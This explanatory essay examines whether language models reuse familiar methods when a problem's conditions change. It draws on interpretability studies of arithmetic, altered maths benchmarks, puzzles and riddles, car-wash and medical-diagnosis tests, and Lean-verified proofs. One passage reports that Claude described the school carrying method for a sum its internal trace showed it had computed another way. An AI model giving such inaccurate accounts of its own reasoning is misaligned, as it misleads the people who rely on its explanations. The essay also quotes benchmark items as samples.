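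Other researchers have looked for a representation of the board inside such networks with a *probe*, a simple model trained to read a fact from a network's internal activity. The results depend partly on whether the probe is trained to distinguish black pieces from white or the current player's pieces from the opponent's. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The same caution applies to the ellipses and forces that Liu, Sanborn and colleagues found.

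### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to interfere with the calculation and see whether the answer changes. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this for simple arithmetic problems in four language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They describe the procedure mainly for Llama 3 8B, with the example 226 − 68 = 158.

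They first identified which components of the network contributed to its answers. They recorded the network's internal activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and copied one component's activity into the run for 226 − 68. If this made the correct answer, 158, less likely, that component contributed to the answer. They repeated this for the other components, then replaced the activity of the unimportant ones with average values. The remaining components accounted for 96% of the network's performance on problems it normally got right.

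Next, they examined individual *neurons*, the small units that make up much of a network. About 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough for high performance. Many responded to simple patterns in the numbers. One was active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it made answers in that range more likely. Others responded to properties of a single number, such as whether it was even. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule of this kind.

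Several rules together can give an answer that none of them gives alone. Suppose one group of neurons boosts numbers from 150 to 180, another boosts those from 140 to 165, and a third boosts those ending in 8. Only 158 fits all three.

Finally, the researchers checked that the rules caused the correct answers. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on problems that did not fit it. Switching off neurons for several rules that fitted a particular problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons.

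Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of rules of thumb. It differs from both a memorised list of sums and a single algorithm, such as the column method taught in schools. It is not necessarily a fault. If the rules together picked out the right answer for every pair of numbers up to 1,000, they would be a correct method whose validity condition is that both numbers lie in that range.

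Llama 3 8B made some mistakes within that range. On average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, the opposite of what the researchers expected. However, the rules' total support for the correct number was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong, so the mistakes probably came from imprecise rules rather than missing ones.

Two features of the study limit how widely its conclusion applies. The researchers chose the categories of rules by looking for patterns that people can recognise. The models also represented a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it harder to work digit by digit. Models that split numbers into digits might use a different method.

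### A model's addition and its own account of it

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They built a second network that approximates the model but whose units, called *features*, have more recognisable roles. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced one another and the answer. They then tested such traces by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

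They found two main paths for 36 + 59. One estimated the size of the result by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got its answer. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the trace of its calculation showed the same two paths as before and not this method. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to do sums and learns to explain them through separate processes, and that its explanations imitate those in its training data. A correct explanation of a method is therefore weak evidence that the model used it. However, this model gave its explanation after it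 had answered, and a reasoning model that writes out the carrying before it answers may depend on those steps.

The model had learned the narrow feature for adding 6 and 9 from examples, but used it in many settings besides written sums. In a list of academic references, the feature helped the model predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The sum was 36 + 1959 = 1995, although nothing in the text asked for an addition. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

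Before using this feature, the model has to determine that addition is appropriate and which numbers to add. That step is the closest thing here to checking a validity condition, and Lindsey and colleagues left explaining it to future work. They gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases, so their results show that a mechanism exists but not how often a model uses it.

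### Networks that learned general algorithms

Some networks do learn a single general method. A well-known example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Small transformers trained on some of these sums first memorise them and get new ones wrong. If training continues for much longer, they learn to solve the new ones too, a delayed improvement known as *grokking*.

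Researchers who examined such networks found that they had learned to treat numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 corresponds to 270 degrees and 5 to 150 degrees. The total is 420 degrees, which is one full turn and 60 degrees, the position of 2. A network can combine two angles x and y with identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

which hold for all angles, so the method works for every pair of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge these findings but say that it is unclear whether they extend to large general-purpose models.

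*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them, at least in part, by a similar clock method. One of these models, GPT-J, was also among the four that Nikankin and colleagues studied. The two descriptions may overlap, since a circle that completes one turn every ten numbers tracks the last digit, and a neuron that responds to position on this circle could appear to follow a rule about last digits. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence for both heuristics and more structured methods and concludes that a unified explanation is still missing.

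These studies also cover only models that are now old. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the scientific interpretation of AI reasoning as still unsettled. Yet a general-purpose model from OpenAI had solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, so a model can evidently produce new and correct mathematics before anyone can explain how.

Even a network with a general algorithm can fail in rare cases. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* worked out the algorithm in a small network trained to add, and used it to find and explain one rare type of sum on which the network was unreliable. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) therefore sets a stricter standard, which includes testing every special case and allows at most one error in a million predictions. In 55555 + 44445 = 100000, for example,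 a carry passes through every digit. Only 0.002% of five-digit sums are like this, so a test of 1,000 random sums has about a 2% chance of including one. Someone who knows that addition depends on carrying can test such sums directly.

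## Mathematics problems changed so that the familiar method fails

Outsiders can rarely control a commercial model's training or look inside it, but they can take problems it already solves, change their meaning, and test it on the new versions. Mathematics suits this kind of test because changing a few words can make a method fail completely while the new problem still has a definite answer.

### New numbers and irrelevant sentences

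Earlier tests mostly changed problems in ways that left the method valid. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned school word problems into templates that a program could fill with new names and numbers. Someone who knows the method should do equally well on every version, but the models' scores varied between versions and fell when the numbers changed.

The same researchers also added sentences that sounded relevant but had no effect on the answer. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such additions lowered accuracy by up to 65%. The rule "use every number in the question" works for most school problems because they contain no spare numbers. A pupil might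 make the same mistake by assuming that the author mentioned the small kiwis for a reason.

Changing the numbers in a problem soon caused much smaller drops in accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues, whose strongest model was GPT-4, had found relative drops of 58% to 80% when they changed the numbers in competition problems. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made similar changes in *MATH-Perturb*, tested mostly newer models and found no gaps that large. They were mainly interested in a different kind of change, which makes the original method fail.

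### One edit that keeps the method and one that defeats it

The researchers started from MATH, a public collection of problems from American high school competitions. The best models already solved more than 90% of it, so the researchers used only problems from the hardest of its five levels. Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two new versions of each problem. The original method still solves a *simple edit*, while a *hard edit* changes the problem slightly so that this method fails. The final set has 279 original problems, each with one simple edit and one hard edit.

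Most simple edits changed a number, and some asked for a related quantity instead. The hard edits were more varied. An annotator might raise the degree of a polynomial to make it harder to factorise, enlarge a number so that nobody could list all the cases, or remove a symmetry that the original solution relied on.

Both the simple and the hard edits had to change the answer, so a model that repeated a remembered answer would fail on either. Both are therefore meaning-changing edits, but only the hard edit breaks a condition the old method needs to work. The simple edit is a control that tests whether the model can carry out the method on a problem it has not seen.

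The annotators also kept the wording as close to the original as they could. The researchers had a program rank all 279 original problems by similarity to each edited one. Even for the hard edits, the true original nearly always ranked first (a mean reciprocal rank of 0.986, where 1 means first every time).

Each annotator checked their own work, and a second annotator independently confirmed the answer. The researchers then reviewed every problem where the answer from OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, differed from the answer key, and confirmed that the key was right. This review could not catch an error in the key if o1-mini gave the same wrong answer, but it makes it unlikely that wrong keys explain o1-mini's low score on the hard edits.

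Huang and colleagues tested 18 models. The table gives the accuracy of six of them and the number of reversions.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Reversions among errors on hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 10 of 61 |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 5 of 77 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 14 of 169 |
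| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 13 of 171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 18 of 251 |

In their abstract, Huang and colleagues report that o1-mini scored 16.49 percentage points lower on the hard edits than on the simple edits, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 12.9 points lower. Compared with the original problems, the drops on the hard edits are 15.8 and 14.3 points. Seventeen of the 18 models scored between 10 and 25 points lower on the hard edits than on the simple ones. The exception, MetaMath-13B, could not have dropped by 10 points because it solved only 7.5% of the simple edits.

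MetaMath-13B also gives the clearest sign of recall. MATH has a training part and a test part. On problems from the training part, the model solved 32% of the originals but only 7% of their simple edits. On problems from the test part, it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the simple edits. o1-mini's scores on the two parts were within about 4 points of each other on all three versions of the problems, so memory of the training part cannot explain its drop on the hard edits.

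The researchers did not let the models run code, because a short search program would have solved many of the problems. The scores therefore measure how well the models reasoned in text. A coding agent that could test its answers might have done considerably better.

### The round table

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three. Ten of these groups sit together, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the probability is 10/120 = 1/12.

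In the hard edit, the three people give their presentations in a specific order. The first presenter must have been sitting next to the second, and the second next to the third, so the second presenter must be the one in the middle, which the original problem did not require.

Since the order now matters, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible outcomes. The second presenter can be any of the ten people. The first and third must then be that person's two neighbours, in either order, which gives 10 × 2 = 20 successful outcomes. The probability is 20/720 = 1/36. We can also get 1/36 by multiplying the old answer, the 1/12 probability that the three people sit together, by the 1/3 probability that the one in the middle speaks second.

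In one answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the new conditions correctly and correctly inferred that all three people must be sitting together. But it treated this as the only requirement and followed the original solution, getting 1/12. That solution counts groups without regard to order, which is not valid for the hard edit because order can affect the result.

The model answered correctly in 10 of 20 attempts, and three of its ten wrong answers came from this mistake. It could therefore solve the changed problem, but not reliably.

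A second example from the same study shows a different kind of error. The original problem asks for every integer n that satisfies an equation containing n²/4 and n/2, both rounded down. The hard edit replaces these with n²/9 and n/3 and asks only for the smallest solution, which is 10. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini listed all the solutions, 10 and 13, as the original problem required. Huang and colleagues count this as memorisation too, although o1-mini had correctly adapted the calculation by considering remainders after division by 3 instead of 2.

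### Harder problems or misapplied methods

The main objection to the study is that a problem changed so that the old method fails can also be harder. Under the researchers' own rules, a hard edit requires deeper understanding and more difficult skills. A model with no tendency to reuse old methods would still score lower on such problems, so the drop in accuracy cannot measure how often models misapply patterns.

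Reversions, which are wrong answers that match the original problem's answer, are more specific evidence. On the hard edits, nine of o1-mini's 60 errors were reversions, compared with none of its 14 errors on the simple edits. For 15 of the 18 models, reversions made up less than 10% of the errors on hard edits. The count can include coincidences, because both versions of a problem may have small whole numbers as answers. It can also miss cases where a model reuses the old formula with the new numbers, because that usually gives a wrong answer that differs from the original one.

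Huang and colleagues read 20 incorrect solutions from each model and judged that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. By memorisation they mostly mean that a model assumed the original problem's conditions or used its technique without checking that it still applied. Only one response in the study repeated an earlier solution word for word and gave the same answer, so verbatim recall was not the main cause.

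If the 20 cases were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61% for o1-mini and from 11% to 47% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two models misapplied methods at similar rates across the whole set, but o1-mini's share is higher because it made fewer mistakes of other kinds. It failed 56 hard edits after solving an easier version of the same problem, and 40% of 56 is about 22 problems, or 8% of the set. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same calculation gives 25% of 115, which is about 29 problems, or 10%.

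These figures also roughly answer the objection. o1-mini made 46 more errors on the hard edits than on the simple ones. If memorisation caused about 22 errors, about half of the increase had other causes, such as slips in calculation or missed cases. Both explanations have support, and the data are too limited to show which matters more. A better comparison would add new problems that are as hard as the hard edits but don't resemble any well-known problem. Altered puzzles can avoid the objection in another way, since changing a condition sometimes makes the puzzle easier.

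### Showing the model the original solution

In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues put the original problem and its solution in the prompt before asking the edited question. This raised nearly every model's score on the simple edits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, for example, rose from 58.4% to 83.2%.

On the hard edits, showing the original solution still raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, from 38.7% to 49.5%, but left o1-mini's at 78.5%. o1-mini solved 24 problems that it had failed without the solution, but failed 24 that it had solved. The researchers conclude that an old solution can supply useful knowledge but can also mislead a model that overlooks how the problem has changed.

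Some of these switches would probably have happened anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently on different attempts. Chance alone would also tend to produce equal numbers of gains and losses. Measuring the misleading effect would require asking the edited questions twice without the old solution and counting how many answers changed. Overall, the original solution was also more useful than an unrelated one. With a random problem from the same subject in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40.9% of the hard edits and o1-mini solved 76.0%.

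Programmers do something similar when they give a model an existing function and ask for a variant. This evidence suggests that the function will usually help if the old method still applies, but that its effect depends more on the model if the method doesn't.

All the commercial models in the study date from 2024, so its scores are poor evidence about current ones. In late 2025, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* reported scores on much harder, olympiad-level problems. GPT-5 averaged 65.6%, and the version of Google's Gemini Deep Think that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 80.0%. These scores show that ability was rising quickly, but not how many of the remaining errors came from misapplied methods.

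### Proofs of open problems

The strongest evidence that AI systems can apply methods correctly comes from new mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that people have used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September 2026. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It states that all the zeta function's zeros of a certain kind lie on one line, and these zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out.

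On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for computer-checked mathematics. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

The central idea adapts a method to a setting where one of its conditions fails. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. One such proof, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on *multiplicity*, the number of times a root is repeated. For instance, the polynomial (x − 2)³ has the root 2 three times. Derivatives can detect this, because the polynomial and its first two derivatives all equal zero at x = 2.

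Whole numbers have no derivatives of this kind, so nobody could copy Stepanov's argument directly. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got round this. As a substitute for multiplicity, they used a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each link imitating multiplicity. Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Misapplying the pattern would have meant treating whole numbers as if they had multiplicity.

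Alpöge chose the general approach, and he writes that Claude far outpaced him near the end, so the proof is evidence of what a person and a model can do together. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 involved less human guidance. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi reports that an internal model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, and produced 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. One of them proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that this proof used many ideas that people had already toyed with but never managed to put together. A proof can reuse familiar ideas and still be highly original, provided that each idea is valid where it is used.

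### How a proof checker enforces conditions

Most theorems have *hypotheses*, statements that must be true before the theorem applies. They are the validity conditions of mathematics. A human author can forget one, but Lean does not accept a use of a theorem without a proof of every hypothesis. A small example shows how this works:

```lean
theorem double_half (n : Nat) (h : n % 2 = 0) :
    2 * (n / 2) = n := by omega

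example : 2 * (6 / 2) = 6 := double_half 6 rfl
```

The theorem concerns halving a whole number and then doubling the result. In Lean, dividing one whole number by another drops any remainder, so the original number comes back only if it was even. The hypothesis `h` therefore requires that dividing n by 2 leave a remainder of 0. The `omega` procedure proves the theorem automatically.

The last line applies the theorem to 6, which requires supplying the number and a proof that it is even. Here the proof is `rfl`, which has Lean compute both sides of the equation and check that they match. For 7, Lean would require a proof that 1 equals 0, and since none exists, it would reject the line. The conclusion would have been false, since 7 / 2 gives 3 and doubling that gives 6, not 7.

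A theorem about binary search would similarly take a proof that the list is sorted as one of its inputs. A small program called the *kernel* does Lean's final checking. It applies the same rules to every line of a proof, regardless of whether the argument looks familiar or plausible. Even in a proof of 17 million lines, every theorem is therefore used only where its hypotheses hold.

However, the condition must be checked when the theorem is used in a proof, but it may not be checked when the program is run. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. The theorem explicitly requires the data to be smaller than 1,024³ bytes, or about 1.07 billion. Anyone who cites it in another proof must show that their data meet this requirement, but anyone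 can run the program on a larger file, for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

Checkers can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that made a bogus proof of a famous theorem look as if Lean had checked it. To guard against such faults, the Lean and Mathlib communities tested the Riemann proof in several ways:

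- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

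The Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in all the others. This leaves little doubt that the proof is valid.

### Why slips remain possible elsewhere

A checked proof contains no misapplied theorem, but readers can't tell from it how many the model tried first, because a checker can reject those attempts before anyone else sees them. Readers also can't tell from OpenAI's 372 groups of results what went wrong on the rest of the roughly 4,000 problems its model attempted. Success on open problems shows what AI systems can achieve with time and checking, while a test like MATH-Perturb estimates how often a single answer is wrong.

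OpenAI's release also shows that errors can get through without a complete check. Less than a day after publishing the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. thezvi notes that all three belonged to a group without Lean proofs. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that the company revised 14 others, in some cases to correct a proof or clarify its hypotheses.

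The wrong sign was a calculation error rather than a misapplied method, but it spread to the other two manuscripts as a misapplied theorem would. Even so, of 722 manuscripts on problems that specialists had failed to solve, only 17 (about 2%) were withdrawn or revised. The true error rate may be higher, since OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

Open problems, unlike altered ones, also have no well-known answer for a model to fall back on, though it may still misapply a familiar method. A model could therefore be excellent at research and still mistake a changed exercise for the familiar one. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the broader possibility that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

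In everyday use, the step most exposed to error is often translating the question into a formal statement, before any proof begins. Experts had settled the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in advance, but a model using Lean on the round-table problem would have to write its own. If it wrote only that the three presenters sit together and left out that the second sits in the middle, it could prove that the probability is 1/12. Lean would accept the proof, because 1/12 is the correct answer to the question the model had written.

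## Well-known puzzles and medical cases with one condition changed

Altered competition problems can be harder than the originals, but changing one condition in a famous puzzle can make it trivial. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. If he rides out on Monday instead, the riddle needs no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. If a model still brings up the horse, the difficulty of the new question can't explain its mistake.

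### The infertile rabbits

The Fibonacci sequence comes from a puzzle about breeding rabbits. It starts with one newborn pair. Each pair takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month, and no rabbit dies. The number of pairs goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the previous two. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changes the puzzle by making the rabbits permanently infertile, so the number of pairs never grows.

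A model that answered without extended reasoning correctly solved a version of the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle in which the rabbits are infertile. A reasoning model noticed the changed condition but dismissed the literal reading as trivial and decided that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile. That assumption restores the original puzzle, in which newborn rabbits can't breed for their first month, and the model went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

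The full test has 80 changed puzzles based on ten well-known ideas, and 84 competition mathematics problems with an unusual condition added, 34 from the AIME, an American competition exam, and 50 from the MATH collection. Jang and colleagues compared models that answer directly with related models that reason at length first, sometimes the same model with its reasoning mode off and on. The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts per question.

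| Direct / reasoning model | Puzzles, direct | Puzzles, reasoning | AIME, direct | AIME, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, off / on | 67.7% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, off / on | 64.5% | 38.0% | 42.7% | 20.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off / on | 73.3% | 52.8% | 50.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% | 45.6% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off / on | 65.9% | 65.6% | 52.2% | 46.1% |
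| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

Reasoning lowered the puzzle scores of both Qwen3 models by more than 25 points, made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and raised the score in the last pair. Inattention was not the main cause of the drops. A judge model that read the start of each response found that Qwen3-32B with reasoning on took in the puzzle's conditions in 96% of attempts, but it solved only 37%.

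Shorter reasoning does not always help. Cutting off Qwen3-32B's reasoning early raised its accuracy on the changed AIME problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered it on the originals from 72.8% to 28.7%. On the changed MATH problems, o4-mini did better when it reasoned more, scoring 38.5% at its highest reasoning setting and 26.5% at its lowest.

### Slips, ambiguous puzzles and wrong answer keys

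A model may treat an odd condition as a mistake in the problem, because puzzles rarely include conditions such as a rabbit population that can't breed. To test this explanation, Jang and colleagues tried three versions of the prompt with added reassurances, for example that the problem contained no typing errors. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the changed AIME problems rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, still far below its 72.8% on the originals. This explanation may account for some of the errors, but if it accounted for all of them, the reassurances should have raised accuracy much more.

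Wrong answer keys may explain some of the remaining gap. A language model proposed the changed mathematics problems, and a second model and a human annotator checked them. Even so, at least three of the six that the paper prints as samples are faulty:

- One asks which values of x make (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) equal to 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so only 3 is correct.
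- Another asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi), where the letters stand for the numbers 1 to 9 and the first six are consecutive. The key says 1/36. However, (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4)/(7 × 8 × 9) is 6/504, or 1/84, which is smaller.
- A third asks for the least value of a + b, where b can be any number greater than 1. There is no least value, because b can always be closer to 1.

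A model gets no credit for correctly solving a problem whose answer key is wrong, so faulty keys can penalise careful reasoning in particular. Six samples are too few to estimate how many of the 84 problems have faulty keys, but they make the low mathematics scores hard to interpret.

The puzzles have a different weakness, because the old method sometimes still works. In one, the task is to measure 3 gallons with jugs of 2, 3, 4 and 5 gallons. The intended answer is to fill the 3-gallon jug, but filling the 5-gallon jug and pouring off 2 gallons also gives 3. As with some of Luchins's water jars, the longer solution is inefficient but correct. In another, the task is to find a scroll in a sorted row with the fewest inspections, when its position is already known. Binary search is unnecessary, and the answer key gives one inspection, but a reader could fairly answer zero. Jang and colleagues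 added instructions such as "find the simplest valid solution" where they saw more than one plausible answer.

Some collections also contain puzzles chosen because models fail them. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), people edited famous puzzles to make them trivial and were instructed to check that large models still gave the old answer or used the old solution. Failure rates on such a collection show that models make these mistakes, but not how often they would make them on puzzles chosen without this check.

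### Riddles with the trick removed

The cowboy riddle comes from *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), in which Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each so that the literal answer became correct. They gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 adults, who each saw six questions.

| | Original riddles | Riddles with the trick removed |
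|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models made 90.8% of their errors on the changed riddles because they looked for a trick that was no longer there. Ambiguity is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers accepted any logically valid answer, and a stricter marking scheme gave the same pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to a literal answer. The researchers did not use any model's reasoning mode, so the results don't show whether it would have helped.

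To measure how well the models remembered the original riddles, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. When models remembered a riddle better, they solved the original more often and the changed version less often.

People got about one in five of the changed riddles wrong, so a perfect score is the wrong standard for models. But comparing models with these people is not quite fair to the models. The people solved only half of the original riddles, and the researchers excluded answers from those who already knew the riddle. People who have never heard the original answer can't revert to it. A closer comparison would use people who know the riddles well, since the Einstellung experiments found that practicing one solution leads people to reuse it too.

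### Walking to the car wash

A model can make a similar mistake even when the question isn't based on a famous puzzle. In February 2026, a question about someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away spread across social media. Many models advised walking, which is usually sensible over that distance but would leave the car behind.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a post for the software company Opper, Wunderlich asked each model ten times whether to drive or walk to a car wash. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, were right every time, and 33 were never right. Of 10,000 people given the same question with the choices "drive" and "walk", 71.5% correctly chose to drive, which was better than most of the models but worse than the best ones.

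Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, broadened the test to 100 questions in 20 categories. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.3% with extended reasoning and 77.3% without it, and GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% and 70.7%. The older GPT-4o scored 39.7%. The category closest to the car-wash question includes questions about returning a rental car to an agency across the street and taking a boat to a repair dock. Average accuracy in that category was 40.0%, ranging from zero for GPT-4o to 73% for Claude Opus 4.6. Questions about exponential growth were the easiest, with 95.0% accuracy.

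The category scores are rough because each category has only five questions. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the totals (such as 241 correct out of 300) imply three, so one answer changes a model's category score by almost 7 points. Every model failed the same three questions in every run, and without a human baseline, it is hard to know whether the models or the questions were at fault.

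Even a correct answer does not show that a model used the condition. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking. The preference faded with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, whereas distance would have made no difference if the need to bring the car had determined the answer. Six models preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh chose driving, but its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop 10 metres away.

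The same researchers then wrote 100 pairs in which a small edit removes the hidden condition from one version. If the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking is fine. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option, such as driving, in 100% of cases where the condition applied, but also in 18% of cases where it didn't. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 92% and 31%, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 99% and 12%. Human raters chose the cautious option 96% and 10% of the time, but the researchers had used the same ratings to select the pairs, which biases the comparison in the raters' favour. The best models came close to people on these pairs. The car-wash type of condition remained the hardest. When someone asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to their car, models said "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

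Models often fail to use a relevant fact they have learned. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials when a short prompt gave it a structure for its reasoning. When the same structure was part of a longer prompt of the kind used in commercial products, the model answered correctly in 0% to 30% of trials.

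Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, counted how often models noticed an obstacle and carried on anyway. Each of their 1,145 requests contains something impossible, such as using a lighter 50 metres under water, along with numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. GLM-5.1 pointed out the obstacle and declined on 27.1% of requests, but on another 44.0% it recognised the obstacle and still did as asked. Claude Opus 4.7 declined most often, on 54.8% of requests, followed by GPT-5.5 on 45.5%. Failure rates in everyday use would differ, because Wu and colleagues kept requests that had already fooled a strong model. The results also predate the models released in autumn 2026, and the 31-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on Tang's questions shows how quickly such scores can become outdated.

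### A diagnosis with one fact replaced

In medicine, a familiar set of symptoms can point to the wrong disease if one detail differs. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,383 pairs of nearly identical patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. In one pair, both versions describe a 22-year-old man with sudden stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat, low oxygen and a relative who had a collapsed lung. In the first version, he has previously had a collapsed lung himself, and the intended diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the second, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, and the intended diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled to the lungs. The model in the example diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

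The main measure, the *bias trap rate*, is the share of pairs in which the model repeated its first diagnosis for the second version, among pairs whose first version it diagnosed correctly. It was 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51.9% for GPT-5 and 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In every 100 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro got the first version right in about 54. Of these 54, it repeated the old diagnosis in 33, gave the new one correctly in 11 and named some other disease in 10.

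Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 54% of the first versions right, partly because Chen and colleagues kept difficult cases, in which the source data gave the two leading diagnoses almost equal probability. A model that can't tell two diseases apart will tend to name the same one both times, and if it happens to be right the first time, the second answer counts as a reversion. The trap rate therefore includes both misapplied patterns and failures to tell the diseases apart.

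Some evidence suggests that the models could recognize diagnoses they failed to produce. The test included a pair only if at least two of three models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, confirmed that the second description pointed to the new diagnosis. All three often missed that diagnosis when they had to produce it without a suggestion, though confirming a suggested answer is easier. Physicians approved 96.1% of a sample of 1,500 pairs, but they rated the pairs rather than diagnosing the patients, so the study has no human trap rate.

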